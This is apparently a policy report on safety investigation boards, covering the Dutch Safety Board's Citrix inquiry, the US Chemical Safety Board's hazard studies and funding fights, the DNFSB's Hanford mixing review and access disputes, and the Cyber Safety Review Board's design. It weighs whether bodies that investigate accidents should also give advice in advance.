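On December 17, 2019, the American company Citrix disclosed a weakness in software that many organisations use to give staff remote access to their systems. It offered a temporary fix, but many organisations had not applied it when attackers reached them. The board's report on the episode, *Vulnerable through software*, appeared two years later, so it too followed actual harm. According to *Reactie OvV onderzoek Citrix* (2022), a letter from the Dutch employers' organisations VNO-NCW and MKB-Nederland, the board also looked at other attacks through software weaknesses.

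Cyberattacks fit the board's founding act less well than earthquakes do, because stolen data is not obviously damage to property. An attack on a hospital, though, could clearly endanger patients. A law creating an AI incident agency would have the same problem if it defined harm in physical terms.

The board's chairman, former finance minister Jeroen Dijsselbloem, said that the Netherlands had no national structure for warning all potential victims in time, according to HSD Foundation's *Fundamental Intervention Necessary for Dutch Digital Safety* (2021). The Dutch Safety Board's *Fundamental intervention is needed to ensure Dutch digital safety and security* recommends that one official and a central service oversee digital security across government, with the power to intervene, an arrangement similar to the way governments control their budgets. It also recommends making larger companies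 legally accountable for how they manage digital security.

These recommendations are close to the general policy advice that the 2002 memorandum had ruled out. The board could answer that it had investigated a real event and found weaknesses in how government was organised. That answer is reasonable, but it would justify advice on almost any policy, since a large enough accident usually has some cause in how a country is governed.

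The justice minister sent the report to parliament on the day it appeared. In the accompanying letter, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2021), the minister wrote that the Citrix problem had made society's dependence on digital systems widely visible. On June 15, 2022, a day short of six months after publication, the government asked for more time to prepare its substantive reply in its *Brief inzake het verzoek tot uitstel van de reactie op het rapport* (2022). At about the same time, BSA (2022), which represents software companies, supported the overall aim of improving digital security and pointed out that Citrix had not been a member.

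### Evaluations and the charge of making policy

The law requires regular evaluations of the board, and there have been four. The second concluded in 2014 that the board worked well and plausibly contributed to safety, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de Rijkswet Onderzoeksraad voor veiligheid in verband met enkele aanpassingen* (2018). In the third, in 2019, the evaluators considered the board's independence sufficiently secure and encouraged it to have more contact with the organisations it advises, apparently because they thought it was too distant from them.

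The fourth is the 2024 evaluation by Schelfhout and colleagues, which covers the years in which the road and software reports appeared. It found that the board had an excellent reputation and that government, industry and the public took its investigations seriously. The evaluators relied on documents and interviews, and the board had representatives on the committee that accompanied their work. Their findings are fairly good evidence of the board's standing among the organisations it deals with, but weaker evidence on whether witnesses have become more guarded.

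In the board's 2019 annual report, the chairman wrote that the board normally takes existing policy as given but must sometimes question whether a whole system is tenable. Schelfhout and colleagues' evaluation found no agreement within the board on when it should do so. The researchers also heard in interviews that questioning a system could look political and cast doubt on the board's impartiality.

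Outsiders were more worried about the subjects the board was choosing. In 2023 it announced digital, ecological and social safety as themes for future work. Some interviewees feared that this would damage a reputation built on expertise in physical accidents, and noted that other institutes already studied these subjects. This objection is different from bias, because a body can be impartial about social safety and still know too little about it.

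The board had long declined to define what it meant by a gain in safety, partly because it feared an almost philosophical debate. In its response to the evaluation, it acknowledged that the term needed clarifying. A definition would help outsiders judge whether a new theme fell within the board's remit, but it would not settle when the board should challenge government policy.

The wide remit has also taken up the board's time. It completed six to eight large investigations a year between 2014 and 2018, but two or three a year from 2021 to 2023. Schelfhout and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to three large inquiries into the handling of the coronavirus pandemic, and partly to work on a backlog of compulsory cases. The pandemic inquiries examined events that had already happened, but a large advance review could displace other work in the same way.

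### Checking its own advice

The board's founding act allows it to investigate whether others have carried out its recommendations. It did this for Groningen in March 2017, and the minister responded three months later in *Gaswinning* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2017). The board was judging how others had acted on its advice, but it had an interest in treating the advice itself as sound.

When the board later planned to study why recipients did or did not follow its recommendations, some members of parliament asked whether the justice ministry would be a more logical choice to do this. According to the Tweede Kamer, the minister answered that recipients decide what to do with a recommendation and that the responsible minister can account for this to parliament, and saw no reason to change the system. This left the objection largely unanswered, because the members had asked who should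 study the recipients' decisions.

The board also continues to defend its advice in public. Its first pandemic report recommended better preparation for large crises. In February 2026 it was "very concerned" that a new government was cutting the pandemic preparedness budget, according to a headline in NL Times' *Dutch Safety Board*. If another pandemic went badly, the board would have to investigate the effects of a cut it had already criticised.

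No clear example has emerged of the board investigating a later failure in gas extraction, driver assistance or software on which it had advised. Such a case could resemble the 2025 breach at the Dutch prosecution service, which had to take most of its systems offline because of another weakness in Citrix software. The national cyber security centre had issued warnings in June and early July, and the justice ministry said the department had installed the recommended patches, but these had not fully removed the flaw, according to DutchNews.nl (2025).

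Investigators of that breach would have to ask whether the 2021 remedies could have prevented it. Better warnings would probably not have been enough, since the department had received the warnings and acted on them. The board would have to be willing to find its own recommendations insufficient, or let someone else assess them.

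## The US Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates fires, explosions and toxic leaks at plants that make or use chemicals. Dutch law ties each investigation to an event that has already happened, but the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which created the CSB, also let it study potential releases "whether or not an accidental release has occurred", as long as there is evidence of a hazard. The NTSB can make safety studies too, but for the CSB Congress explicitly removed the need for a prior accident.

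The board may draft the rules it wants regulators to issue, but it cannot issue them itself. Its only rule-making power is to require companies to report accidental releases to it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, must answer the board's recommendations in writing within 180 days and explain any refusal. Companies have no such duty, though industry adopts the vast majority of the recommendations, according to the University of Michigan School of Public Health's *Refinery fires, other chemical disasters may no longer get safety investigations*. The law bars anyone from using the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

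The board opened in January 1998. It was designed to have five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Its budget is now about $14 million a year.

### Reactive chemicals

In April 1998 an explosion at a dye plant in Paterson, New Jersey, injured nine workers. The cause was a runaway reaction, in which chemicals give off heat faster than the equipment can remove it, so the mixture gets hotter and reacts faster. The board's staff wanted to know how common such accidents were, but found that nobody was counting them.

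For *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), the board searched more than 40 sources for serious American incidents between January 1980 and June 2001. It also surveyed companies, visited plants and held a public hearing. It found 167 incidents, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people.

The study mainly criticized how regulators decided which plants to cover. OSHA's process safety rule, issued in 1992, applied mainly to flammable substances and 137 listed chemicals, only 38 of which were chosen for being highly reactive. But many chemicals that are stable in a drum become dangerous when heated or mixed with something else. More than half of the 167 incidents involved chemicals that neither OSHA's rule nor the EPA's equivalent covered. The board asked both regulators to extend their rules to reactive hazards, and asked OSHA to use objective criteria that accounted for conditions in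 the plant.

The count was probably too low, because the sources were incomplete. The board also had no figures for plants that handled the same chemicals safely, so the count could not show how many accidents a wider rule would prevent. In over 90 percent of the cases, published literature had already described the hazard. One could conclude from this that companies needed a legal duty to check the literature, or that they only needed better guidance.

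Unions petitioned OSHA for a stricter rule in 1995, after an explosion in Lodi, New Jersey, killed five workers. OSHA took the subject off its regulatory agenda in 2001. After the study, it chose guidance over a rule change, offering training and forming an alliance with industry groups. The board rated this response unacceptable in 2004. The EPA did not extend its rule either, but New Jersey extended its own in 2003.

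In December 2007 a runaway reaction at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, killed four people. The board had to investigate an accident of a kind it had already studied. It found that the company had not recognised the hazard, and recommended that chemical engineering degrees teach students about reactive chemicals. This went beyond its 2002 advice to regulators, so the board evidently did not consider that advice sufficient.

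### Combustible dust

Three dust explosions that killed 14 workers in 2003 led to the second study. The factories, in North Carolina, Kentucky and Indiana, made rubber parts for medical products, car insulation and aluminium wheels. Fine particles of many ordinary materials can explode if enough are suspended in air. A small initial blast often shakes more dust off beams and ceilings, and the second explosion is usually the one that destroys the building.

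For its *Combustible Dust Hazard Study* (2006), the board again searched government records, news reports and other sources. It found 281 dust fires and explosions between 1980 and 2005, which killed 119 workers and injured 718. It left out grain elevators and coal mines, which already had their own rules. The board recommended that OSHA write a dust standard for general industry, drawing on existing voluntary fire codes, and increase inspections in the meantime.

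OSHA began an inspection programme in October 2007. Four months later, sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery near Savannah, Georgia, and killed 14 workers. The House of Representatives passed a bill to force OSHA to issue a combustible dust standard, but the Senate did not. OSHA started work on a full standard in 2009 and added combustible dust to its hazard-labelling rules in 2012. It stopped work on the standard in 2017.

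Imperial Sugar is a better test of prejudgment than most of the NTSB's cases. The CSB had recommended that OSHA issue a dust standard, and 15 months later it was investigating a dust explosion that such a standard might have prevented. Its 2009 report repeated the recommendation. But most of its findings concerned the refinery, where the company had let sugar dust build up for years and had enclosed a conveyor belt without ventilating it. Those findings came from physical evidence and interviews, so anyone who doubted the board's motives could check them without accepting its view of what OSHA should do.

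### The safety case dispute

On August 6, 2012, a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and a cloud of vapour engulfed 19 workers. Eighteen escaped before the cloud caught fire, and the other, a refinery firefighter inside a fire engine, got out through the flames. About 15,000 people in nearby communities sought medical treatment. The board published its interim findings on the pipe in April 2013. Its staff then drafted a second, broader report on whether the American way of regulating refineries worked.

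Under the existing model, a refinery had to analyse its hazards and follow management procedures, but it did not have to convince a regulator that the plant was safe enough. The staff proposed that California replace this with a "safety case" regime, which Britain had adopted for offshore platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator identifies everything that could cause a major accident, describes the safeguards, and argues in writing that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Specialists at the regulator examine the argument, and if they reject it, the platform may not operate.

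The proposal resembled the NTSB's advice after the Tempe crash, since an investigator was asking somebody else to check safety in advance, and the CSB itself would not have approved any refinery. The recommendation was still very ambitious to draw from one fire, and it relied mostly on comparisons with other countries, whose accident figures are hard to compare with American ones.

At a public meeting in Richmond in January 2014, two of the three board members, Mark Griffon and Beth Rosenberg, voted to postpone the report. They wanted more evidence that the model would work in the United States, where regulators had few engineers qualified to judge a safety case. The chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, voted against the delay. Oil companies also opposed the proposal, but the board was not split between supporters and critics of industry, since all three members were appointees of President Obama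 with backgrounds in workers' health.

Later in 2014 the board adopted a softer version, which asked California to add parts of the safety case model to its existing rules. California's new refinery regulations, which took effect in 2017, require companies to look for ways to remove a hazard before relying on alarms and procedures, and to study how corrosion and similar processes could damage their equipment. The state would probably not have followed the board's advice this far if it had rejected the board as biased, although unions and local residents had pressed for many of the same changes.

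The dispute delayed the report on regulation by most of a year. It did not change the findings about the pipe, because the board had already published them separately.

### Management troubles

The vote came during a worse crisis over the board's management, but the complaints about management predate the dispute over the safety case. In July 2013 the EPA's inspector general, who also oversees the CSB, criticised the board for taking too long over investigations. That September the inspector general told Congress that the board was withholding documents from an inquiry into whether its officials had improperly learned the names of whistleblowers.

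At a House hearing in June 2014, Rosenberg, who had just resigned, described an agency whose leaders punished disagreement. Investigators had left, and the report on a 2010 refinery explosion that killed seven people in Anacortes, Washington, had taken four years. Moure-Eraso resigned in March 2015 under pressure from both parties and the White House. He was accused mainly of mistreating staff, using private email for official business and trying to concentrate power in the chairman's office.

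The argument over safety cases probably made relations between the members worse, and drafting the proposal took up investigators' time. But a well-run board could have survived the same argument. The troubles also returned without any such dispute, and another chair, Katherine Lemos, resigned in 2022 after the backlog had grown again. The board has since cleared the backlog, issuing 161 recommendations in the process, according to its *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026).

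### The proposal to close the board

In May 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to give the board no money for the 2026 budget year, which began that October. Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025) notes that the president could not simply disband the board, because a statute had created it. The proposed budget law would have "permanently cancelled" the board by September 30, 2026, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board faces elimination in White House FY 2026 budget proposal*.

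The first reason given in the justification was duplication, because the EPA and OSHA can also investigate chemical accidents. The second was that the board "generates unprompted studies of the chemical industry" and recommends policies it has "no authority to create or enforce", and that this work belonged in agencies that could issue regulations.

The Spokesman-Review reported that these words appeared in a budget request under the board's name. The board probably did not choose them. Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader comment* (2025) doubted that the board had written the three-paragraph document, and in June the board released a video promoting its work.

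The board's two main studies each followed explosions it had investigated, and each was largely a count of past accidents, so "unprompted" describes them poorly. The complaint that the board can't enforce its recommendations is accurate, but Congress designed it that way. If the board could enforce them, it would be a regulator, and would eventually have to investigate accidents at plants that had followed its own rules. Moving the studies to OSHA would also be a problem, because the main finding of both was that OSHA's rules had gaps.

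### The replies

The board's staff answered the charge of duplication by saying that no other federal agency investigates chemical disasters (Sherwood, 2026, *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*). This is not literally true, because OSHA and the EPA also investigate such accidents, but they mainly look for violations of their rules, whereas the board also asks whether the rules were good enough. Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, said that the board could investigate matters that OSHA could not, and that it helped both regulators improve their standards (Chemical Processing, *Chemical Industry Pushes Back on Trump Plan to Axe Safety Watchdog*).

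The most telling support came from industry. The American Chemistry Council, which represents large chemical manufacturers, opposed the cut, and a lawyer for employers said OSHA could not fill the gap, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* (2025). These companies would have had to pay for the rules the board kept recommending, and the proposal gave them an easy opportunity to object if they thought its advice made its investigations unfair.

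The companies may also have had selfish reasons for wanting to keep the board. It explains accidents without fining anyone, and a company can learn about its own plant from a competitor's explosion. The United Steelworkers, whose members work in refineries and chemical plants, also wanted to keep the board.

### Whether the studies caused the attack

The studies were probably not the main cause, because attempts to do without the board began before it had published any. To save money, the Clinton administration tried in the mid-1990s to leave the board unfunded and have the EPA and OSHA do its work. In every budget of his first term, Trump asked Congress to eliminate the board.

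The administration's reasons for defunding the board have also changed. It again proposed no money for 2027, but the Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* mentions only a plan to "streamline functions across government". The document drops the complaint about studies and even lists "special studies" among the board's ordinary functions. In June 2026 the White House budget office told Sherwood that the board was redundant and "an unconstitutional independent agency". The constitutional argument resembles the one the Supreme Court accepted in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and it would also apply to a board that had never done a study.

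Some evidence points the other way. A 2017 budget document said the board's emphasis on more regulation had frustrated both regulators and industry, so the objection to its advice predates 2025. The board also published a study in 2024 on valves that let workers stop a leak from a safe distance. An agency that kept recommending rules was an obvious target for an administration that wanted fewer of them.

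But the board also recommends new rules after accident investigations, as it did after the Chevron fire, so giving up its studies would have addressed only part of the complaint. The studies seem to have given the administration another reason to close an agency it already wanted to close on other grounds.

### What Congress decided

Congress refused to close the board in 2026. The House first allocated $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million, and they settled on $14 million. The bill containing the money passed 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. Trump signed it on January 23, 2026. The votes were on a large package, so they show only that few legislators objected to keeping the board.

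The next attempt was under way when a tank of caustic liquid ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, on May 26, 2026, and killed 11 people. The board sent a team while a House committee was preparing to cut the board's budget to about $8 million. On June 3 the committee adopted an amendment from Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, the local member of Congress, that restored the full $14 million (Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026)).

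By mid-November Congress had not settled the budget for 2027. Over the summer each chamber had passed a stopgap bill to keep agencies such as the board at their 2026 funding into December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own full-year bill on November 12.

The board could still stop working without any decision by Congress. Trump has left three of its five seats empty, and the two remaining members cannot act when they disagree. If one of them left, the other could approve a budget but not an investigation report or a safety recommendation, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026). Sylvia Johnson's five-year term, which began in February 2022, will expire first.

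## The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is the closest existing example of one public body that both reviews safety in advance and investigates accidents. It oversees safety at about 100 facilities where the US Department of Energy (DOE) works on nuclear weapons or deals with the resulting waste. The law requires the board to review the design of each new facility before it is built, and the board investigates if something later goes wrong there. The CSB can study a hazard before an accident, but no law requires it to review a plant before construction.

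Congress created the board in 1988, as the Cold War was ending. The Department of Energy (DOE) both ran the weapons plants and regulated them, and during the Cold War the government had put production ahead of safety. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl helped persuade legislators that DOE needed outside supervision, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Congress let DOE keep both jobs but made the board its independent adviser. The president appoints the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. The board has a staff of about 110.

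### Advice that DOE must answer

The U.S. Code gives the board five functions:

1. Review DOE's safety standards and how each facility applies them.
2. Investigate any event or practice that has harmed public health and safety, or may do so.
3. Analyse design and operating data from any facility.
4. Review the design of a new facility before construction begins, then monitor the building work.
5. Recommend whatever is necessary to protect workers and the public adequately, after considering whether it is technically and economically feasible.

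The board must review a facility's design before construction, whether or not DOE wants its advice. Such a review is advance advice about a specific system. But nothing the board does or fails to do in the review may "delay or prevent" construction. The board cannot license a facility, so DOE can legally build one even if the board still objects.

The board's influence comes mainly from the process that follows a recommendation. The board publishes the recommendation, and the Secretary of Energy must answer in writing. If the Secretary rejects any part, the board can reaffirm its advice. The Secretary must then publish a final decision, with reasons, in the government's official journal and report it to Congress.

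The Secretary can still refuse the board's recommendations. DOE rejected one from 2019 about facilities in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The board's advice isn't binding, but its demands for reports are, so it responded by requiring annual reports on safety improvements there. The U.S. Code also requires DOE to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information the board considers necessary. The board keeps inspectors at five of DOE's ten active defence sites.

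### A different kind of investigation

The board's investigations have a wider purpose than aviation's no-blame investigations. Like an air accident investigator, the board must establish the circumstances of an event and look for links to events elsewhere. But it must also determine whether the Secretary of Energy is properly applying DOE's safety standards, so its investigations are partly compliance checks. The legal provisions on its functions and powers include no statement that it should avoid apportioning blame. The board can compel witnesses to testify, and a court can punish those who refuse.

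The board cannot penalise anyone for what it finds, and it sends its recommendations to the head of DOE, not to a prosecutor. But its witnesses never had the same assurances as witnesses in air crash investigations. The board's record is therefore better evidence on whether one body can review a project's design and also investigate that project than on whether advising would make protected witnesses less candid.

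### The mixing problem at Hanford

The Hanford Site in Washington state produced plutonium for nuclear weapons. It stores 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, many of which have leaked. In 2001 the contractor Bechtel began building the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant, which will turn much of this waste into glass for permanent disposal, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019).

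The design relied on pulse jet mixers to keep the waste stirred in large vessels. Each mixer is a tube that draws in liquid and then pushes it back out with compressed air. It has no moving parts in the vessel, which is useful where radiation makes repairs extremely difficult.

In January 2010 the board warned DOE that the mixers were too weak to handle the fastest-settling particles. These particles could build up in the material left at the bottom when a vessel emptied. If they included enough plutonium, they could start a nuclear chain reaction. They could also trap flammable gas or disrupt the level gauges that the mixers' controls relied on.

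Earlier tests had raised doubts. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one of DOE's own laboratories, had predicted inadequate mixing in some vessels. The project team then replaced its requirement that the mixers lift all solids off the bottom with a less demanding one. The mixers met the new requirement, but PNNL worried that the artificial waste in the tests was easier to mix than the real waste. The tests were also small, and the team had no sound way to predict full-scale performance from them.

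In *Pulse Jet Mixing at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2010), DNFSB recommended that DOE run large-scale tests covering the full range of Hanford's waste, check its computer models against the results, and show that operators could take representative samples of a vessel's contents. It also recommended that DOE define how operators would inspect the vessels and remove material from the bottom. Like the NTSB in its advice on the 737 MAX, the board set out what the designers had to establish and left the solution to them, rather than proposing another mixer.

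### Two acceptances

DOE accepted the recommendation in February 2011. DNFSB (2011) wrote that the response "says it is an acceptance" but in fact rejected two parts of the recommendation. DOE planned to finish validating its main computer model before the large-scale tests began, so the tests could not show whether the model was right. It had also promised that operators would be able to take samples, but not that the samples would be representative. The board reaffirmed the whole recommendation.

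The Secretary, Steven Chu, replied that DOE had meant to clarify its plans, not to reject anything, and accepted the recommendation again. DOE (2011) promised tests in vessels of 4, 8 and 14 feet, and said it would decide later whether a larger vessel was worthwhile. DOE still had not concluded that it needed nearly full-scale results to validate the model. The exchange shows why a duty to give reasons is useful. Counting accepted recommendations would have scored this one as a success in February, when the two sides still disagreed about what DOE had accepted.

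The board approved DOE's detailed plan in January 2012, but by August DOE wanted to revise it. In January 2014 the board closed the recommendation because DOE had developed "an entirely new approach" that made the individual parts irrelevant. DNFSB (2014) stressed that the safety problems remained unresolved.

### Design, cost and delay

DOE eventually ran full-scale tests. A notice on the contractor's website, Hanford Vit Plant, describes a test vessel with six mixers and says the work would lead to restarting engineering and construction on the Pretreatment Facility, which will contain the vessels. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reports advances fixing waste treatment plant technical issues* reported that DOE appeared to have resolved the risks of a chain reaction and of hydrogen explosions, but that the mixing problem was still unresolved.

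In 2010, DOE was committed to starting the plant in 2019, but by 2019 it expected to start treating the less radioactive waste by 2023 and the high-level waste by 2036.

The board's advice probably caused some of the delay, since large tests take time and money. The board acknowledged that further testing could affect the project, but thought it riskier to proceed without knowing the mixers' limits. It also said that design and construction could continue during the tests. PNNL and an independent review team working for DOE had found many of the same weaknesses, so DOE would have had to deal with them even without the board. This makes it hard to separate the cost of the advice from the cost of a flawed design. Fixing the vessels after they had held high-level waste would probably have been much more expensive.

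### The inquiry into safety culture

While reviewing the mixers, the board began an investigation at the same plant. On July 1, 2010, Walter Tamosaitis, an engineering manager for a contractor, raised concerns about the mixing at a project meeting. Managers removed him from the project the next day, and he wrote to the board. Its investigators interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents. They took some of the testimony under oath in closed hearings, and the board kept the record confidential.

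DNFSB's *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011) concluded that managers discouraged technical dissent, especially when it threatened the budget or schedule. In August 2010, for example, the project received a report that plutonium particles in the waste could be larger than its safety analysis assumed. The project did not act on the report until February 2011. It then tentatively concluded that it might no longer be able to rule out an accidental chain reaction.

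Another example came from the board's public hearing on the plant in October 2010. An expert witness declined to defend DOE's figure for how quickly radioactive particles settle out of the air, and senior DOE managers reprimanded the witness afterwards. Although the threat to candour came from the witness's superiors, it arose because the board was questioning a design in public. Advance advice can therefore expose witnesses to retaliation too.

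The board also risked prejudging the investigation. It had already told DOE that the mixing was inadequate, and it published its formal recommendation halfway through the inquiry. Evidence that managers had suppressed similar concerns would help vindicate the board. The investigators limited this risk by leaving the question of unlawful retaliation to others. They also reported that the project was already tracking the technical problems Tamosaitis had listed, a finding in the managers' favour. A lawyer led the inquiry, but the board's deputy technical director assisted, so it was not fully separate from the board's technical work.

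DOE disputed some of the findings. In a letter to Hanford staff published by the radio station KNKX, its deputy secretary wrote that DOE's lawyers had found no inappropriate behaviour by DOE or contractor employees, and that its safety office had found the framework for a strong safety culture in place. But the safety office had also reported that some employees feared retaliation. Managers had escorted employees to the office's interviews, which the board said could make them less willing to speak.

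On June 22, 2011, according to DNFSB (2011), DOE asked for the board's confidential investigative files. Witnesses who had criticised their managers in closed hearings had good reason to worry about that request. DOE accepted the recommendation on June 30, and the board closed it in 2019 after concluding that DOE had adequately addressed the underlying causes.

### No clear case of self-review

Testing self-review would require an accident at a facility whose design the board had already reviewed. Hanford's high-level waste vessels are not yet in use, so they cannot provide a test, and no clear example is known elsewhere. New nuclear facilities are few and take decades to build, so the conflict can rarely arise.

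The board could have to investigate a danger it had warned about at a plutonium plant that DOE is building at the Savannah River Site. In 2024 it questioned the designers' assumption that workers would notice a spill or fire and leave before the radiation harmed them. Boeing made a similar assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS. If workers at the plant fail to notice a leak, the board will be in the same position as the NTSB with Waymo.

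The board's investigation at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where DOE assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, came a little closer to self-review. Workers had complained about quality checks on parts that keep nuclear explosives safe. In October 2025 the board reported 19 ways to improve safety. It has inspectors at Pantex, so an outsider could reasonably ask why they had not found the weaknesses first. Continuous supervision can therefore lead the board to review its own work even when it has given no advice on the design.

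### Cost and duplication

In 2017 the board's chairman, Sean Sullivan, proposed to the White House budget office that the board be abolished. He argued that DOE's own oversight made it unnecessary and that closing it would save money. The proposal failed, and he resigned early the next year.

The Hanford review partly supports the critics. DOE was already paying experts who had identified the main weaknesses, and answering the board took a lot of work. DOE's *Recommendation 2010-2, Pulse Jet Mixing at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* lists 39 letters and notices about that recommendation alone. Some of that work probably lost its value when DOE changed its approach.

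But DOE's experts had not persuaded the project team to keep its original mixing requirement. At the board's hearing, DOE publicly committed to completing the relevant large-scale tests before installing the vessels. An internal expert can find a fault but still be unable to make management explain how it will respond. GAO describes the board as the only federal agency that provides independent safety oversight at these facilities, which is a reason to think that closing it would remove more than duplicate oversight.

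GAO recounts two outside assessments from 2018 that blamed much of the board's declining effectiveness on a divisive relationship among its members. The assessments also blamed poor communication, but not a conflict between advising and investigating. The board's staff satisfaction and engagement score rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 by 2024.

### The fight over access

In 2018 DOE issued an order asserting that it could decide what information the board needed. The dispute extended to studies of nuclear explosive safety. In 2019 the board's chairman wrote to DOE that his staff would attend every stage of these studies, and asked it to put any refusal in writing (letter in Nuclear Watch New Mexico, *DOE Order 140.1*, 2019). Congress then limited DOE's power to deny access, and the two agencies signed an agreement in 2022. The board reported no denials in the first half of 2025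 (DNFSB, 2025).

The dispute returned in March 2026, when senior DOE officials told field offices not to give the board draft standards or documents from internal deliberations. They argued that the board could review only standards already in force (memo attached to a letter from DNFSB, 2026). They stressed that the board was an advisory body, that some buildings at DOE's sites were outside its remit, and that DOE had to protect the confidentiality of executive decisions.

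The board has the better legal argument about access to drafts, although DOE is right that the board's remit has limits. The law gives the board access to information that "the Board considers necessary". Congress also amended the law to forbid the board from publishing confidential deliberations it receives. That rule would have little purpose if DOE could withhold them all.

This dispute is about advice given in advance. DOE was revising its basic nuclear safety rules at the time, and a reviewer that sees a rule only after it takes effect cannot help correct the draft. The memo accused the board of exceeding its authority, but not of bias.

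In July the board told Congress that DOE had explicitly denied eight requests in six months. DNFSB (2026) called its access problems "the most significant in its history". The board could not complete a review of electrical testers at Pantex, where stray electrical energy could endanger a nuclear explosive. DOE had also missed the deadline for responding to the Pantex investigation. This suggests a practical drawback to combining the roles. Both depend on cooperation from the same organisation, so if an argument over draft rules damages relations, investigations can also suffer.

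The advice may not be the main reason for the dispute. DOE is trying to increase weapons production, and the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) describes Project Velocity, a DOE initiative that appears intended to weaken safety rules and oversight. A body that only investigated accidents could also have been inconvenient to such a programme.

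### A board with one member

The board needs three members for a quorum. It fell below that number in January 2025, and when its acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left that October, only Patricia Lee remained. The board shrank because no one replaced the members who left, whereas the president dismissed members of the NTSB.

Filling the seats is slow. Summers and Lee each waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation. A five-year term starts when the previous one ends, even if the seat is empty, so the more recently confirmed of the two joined nearly two years into the term. Congress had also barred members from staying after their terms expired, except to preserve a quorum. Board officials told GAO that the rule was meant to remove members who were not cooperating. It helped end the feuds but made vacancies harder to cover.

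The law lets the chair exercise many of the board's powers, subject to conditions, for the first year without a quorum. That year ended in January 2026. After the first year, according to GAO, the board can essentially offer only non-binding advice. DOE may refuse any of the board's recommendations, but it must publicly accept or reject formal ones, and the board loses the power to issue those.

The staff still inspect sites, and ExchangeMonitor reported that Summers had authorised senior officials to demand reports from DOE. Some DOE officials have cited the lack of a quorum as a reason not to answer certain requests. Lee replied in April that DOE has a duty to cooperate whether or not the Board has a quorum.

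By November 2026 the White House had still not nominated enough board members, according to the Arms Control Association. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board also lacked full access to the nuclear site in Nevada. The public has less information as well, because in July the board suspended many of its regular reports on safety at DOE's sites, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026).

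## The US Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) reviewed serious failures of computer security from 2022 to 2025. President Biden created it by executive order, which any later president can revoke, whereas only Congress can close the DNFSB, even though that board has only one member left. The CSRB also made employees of technology companies full members, while the NTSB lets company specialists help gather facts but keeps them out of the analysis.

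### The idea of a cyber NTSB

In 1991 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, proposed a repository of computer security incidents. Over the next thirty years, others called for an "NTSB" for cyberattacks. Rosenzweig's *The NTSB as a Model for Cybersecurity* (2018) proposed a wholly independent board with no enforcement power. He also noted weaknesses in the comparison with transport. The United States had more than 2,200 breaches in a single year, so the board could not investigate most of them. Attackers could also read its recommendations and choose a new target.

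Interest in a cyber board grew after the discovery in late 2020 of the SolarWinds campaign, in which hackers broke into about nine federal agencies and a hundred companies. In spring 2021, Harvard's Belfer Center held a workshop with more than 70 experts on how the board should work. The organisers' report, *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021), argued that companies' own investigations were no substitute for independent ones, because companies leave out whatever makes them look bad. Few companies would cooperate fully by choice, so the board would probably need power to subpoena evidence.

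Knake and colleagues wanted to copy the NTSB's party system and advised Congress not to give the work to regulators. Senior board members could direct a review, but full-time experts would have to carry it out. Investigating a major incident on one company's network might take a dozen forensic specialists several months.

They also thought a board could study trends as well as incidents. For example, it might investigate why organisations had not installed a defence that experts call "easy" to install. But according to the Belfer Center's *Workshop Organization and Format*, an online extract from the report, senior participants from the technology industry said they already knew what caused major incidents and how to prevent them. Another participant asked why, in that case, there were so many different security standards.

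### A part-time board inside a department

Biden signed the order in May 2021, before the workshop had finished, and the first members took their seats in February 2022. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* allowed up to 20 members. The director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the DHS agency that helps government and industry defend their networks, appointed the members, all of whom had other jobs. The Defense and Justice departments, the FBI and the National Security Agency all had seats, and Robert Silvers, a senior DHS official, was chairman. Seven members came from private firms such as Google, Palo Alto Networks and Verizon, according to written testimony by Herr (2024), a cyber policy researcher at the Atlantic Council.

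The board could not choose its own cases or compel anyone to give evidence. Only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could assign it a review (CISA, 2024). It made its recommendations to the homeland security secretary through CISA's director, as Jeff Greene explains in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025). Greene led the White House team that drafted the order and later joined the board, so he is partly criticizing his own design.

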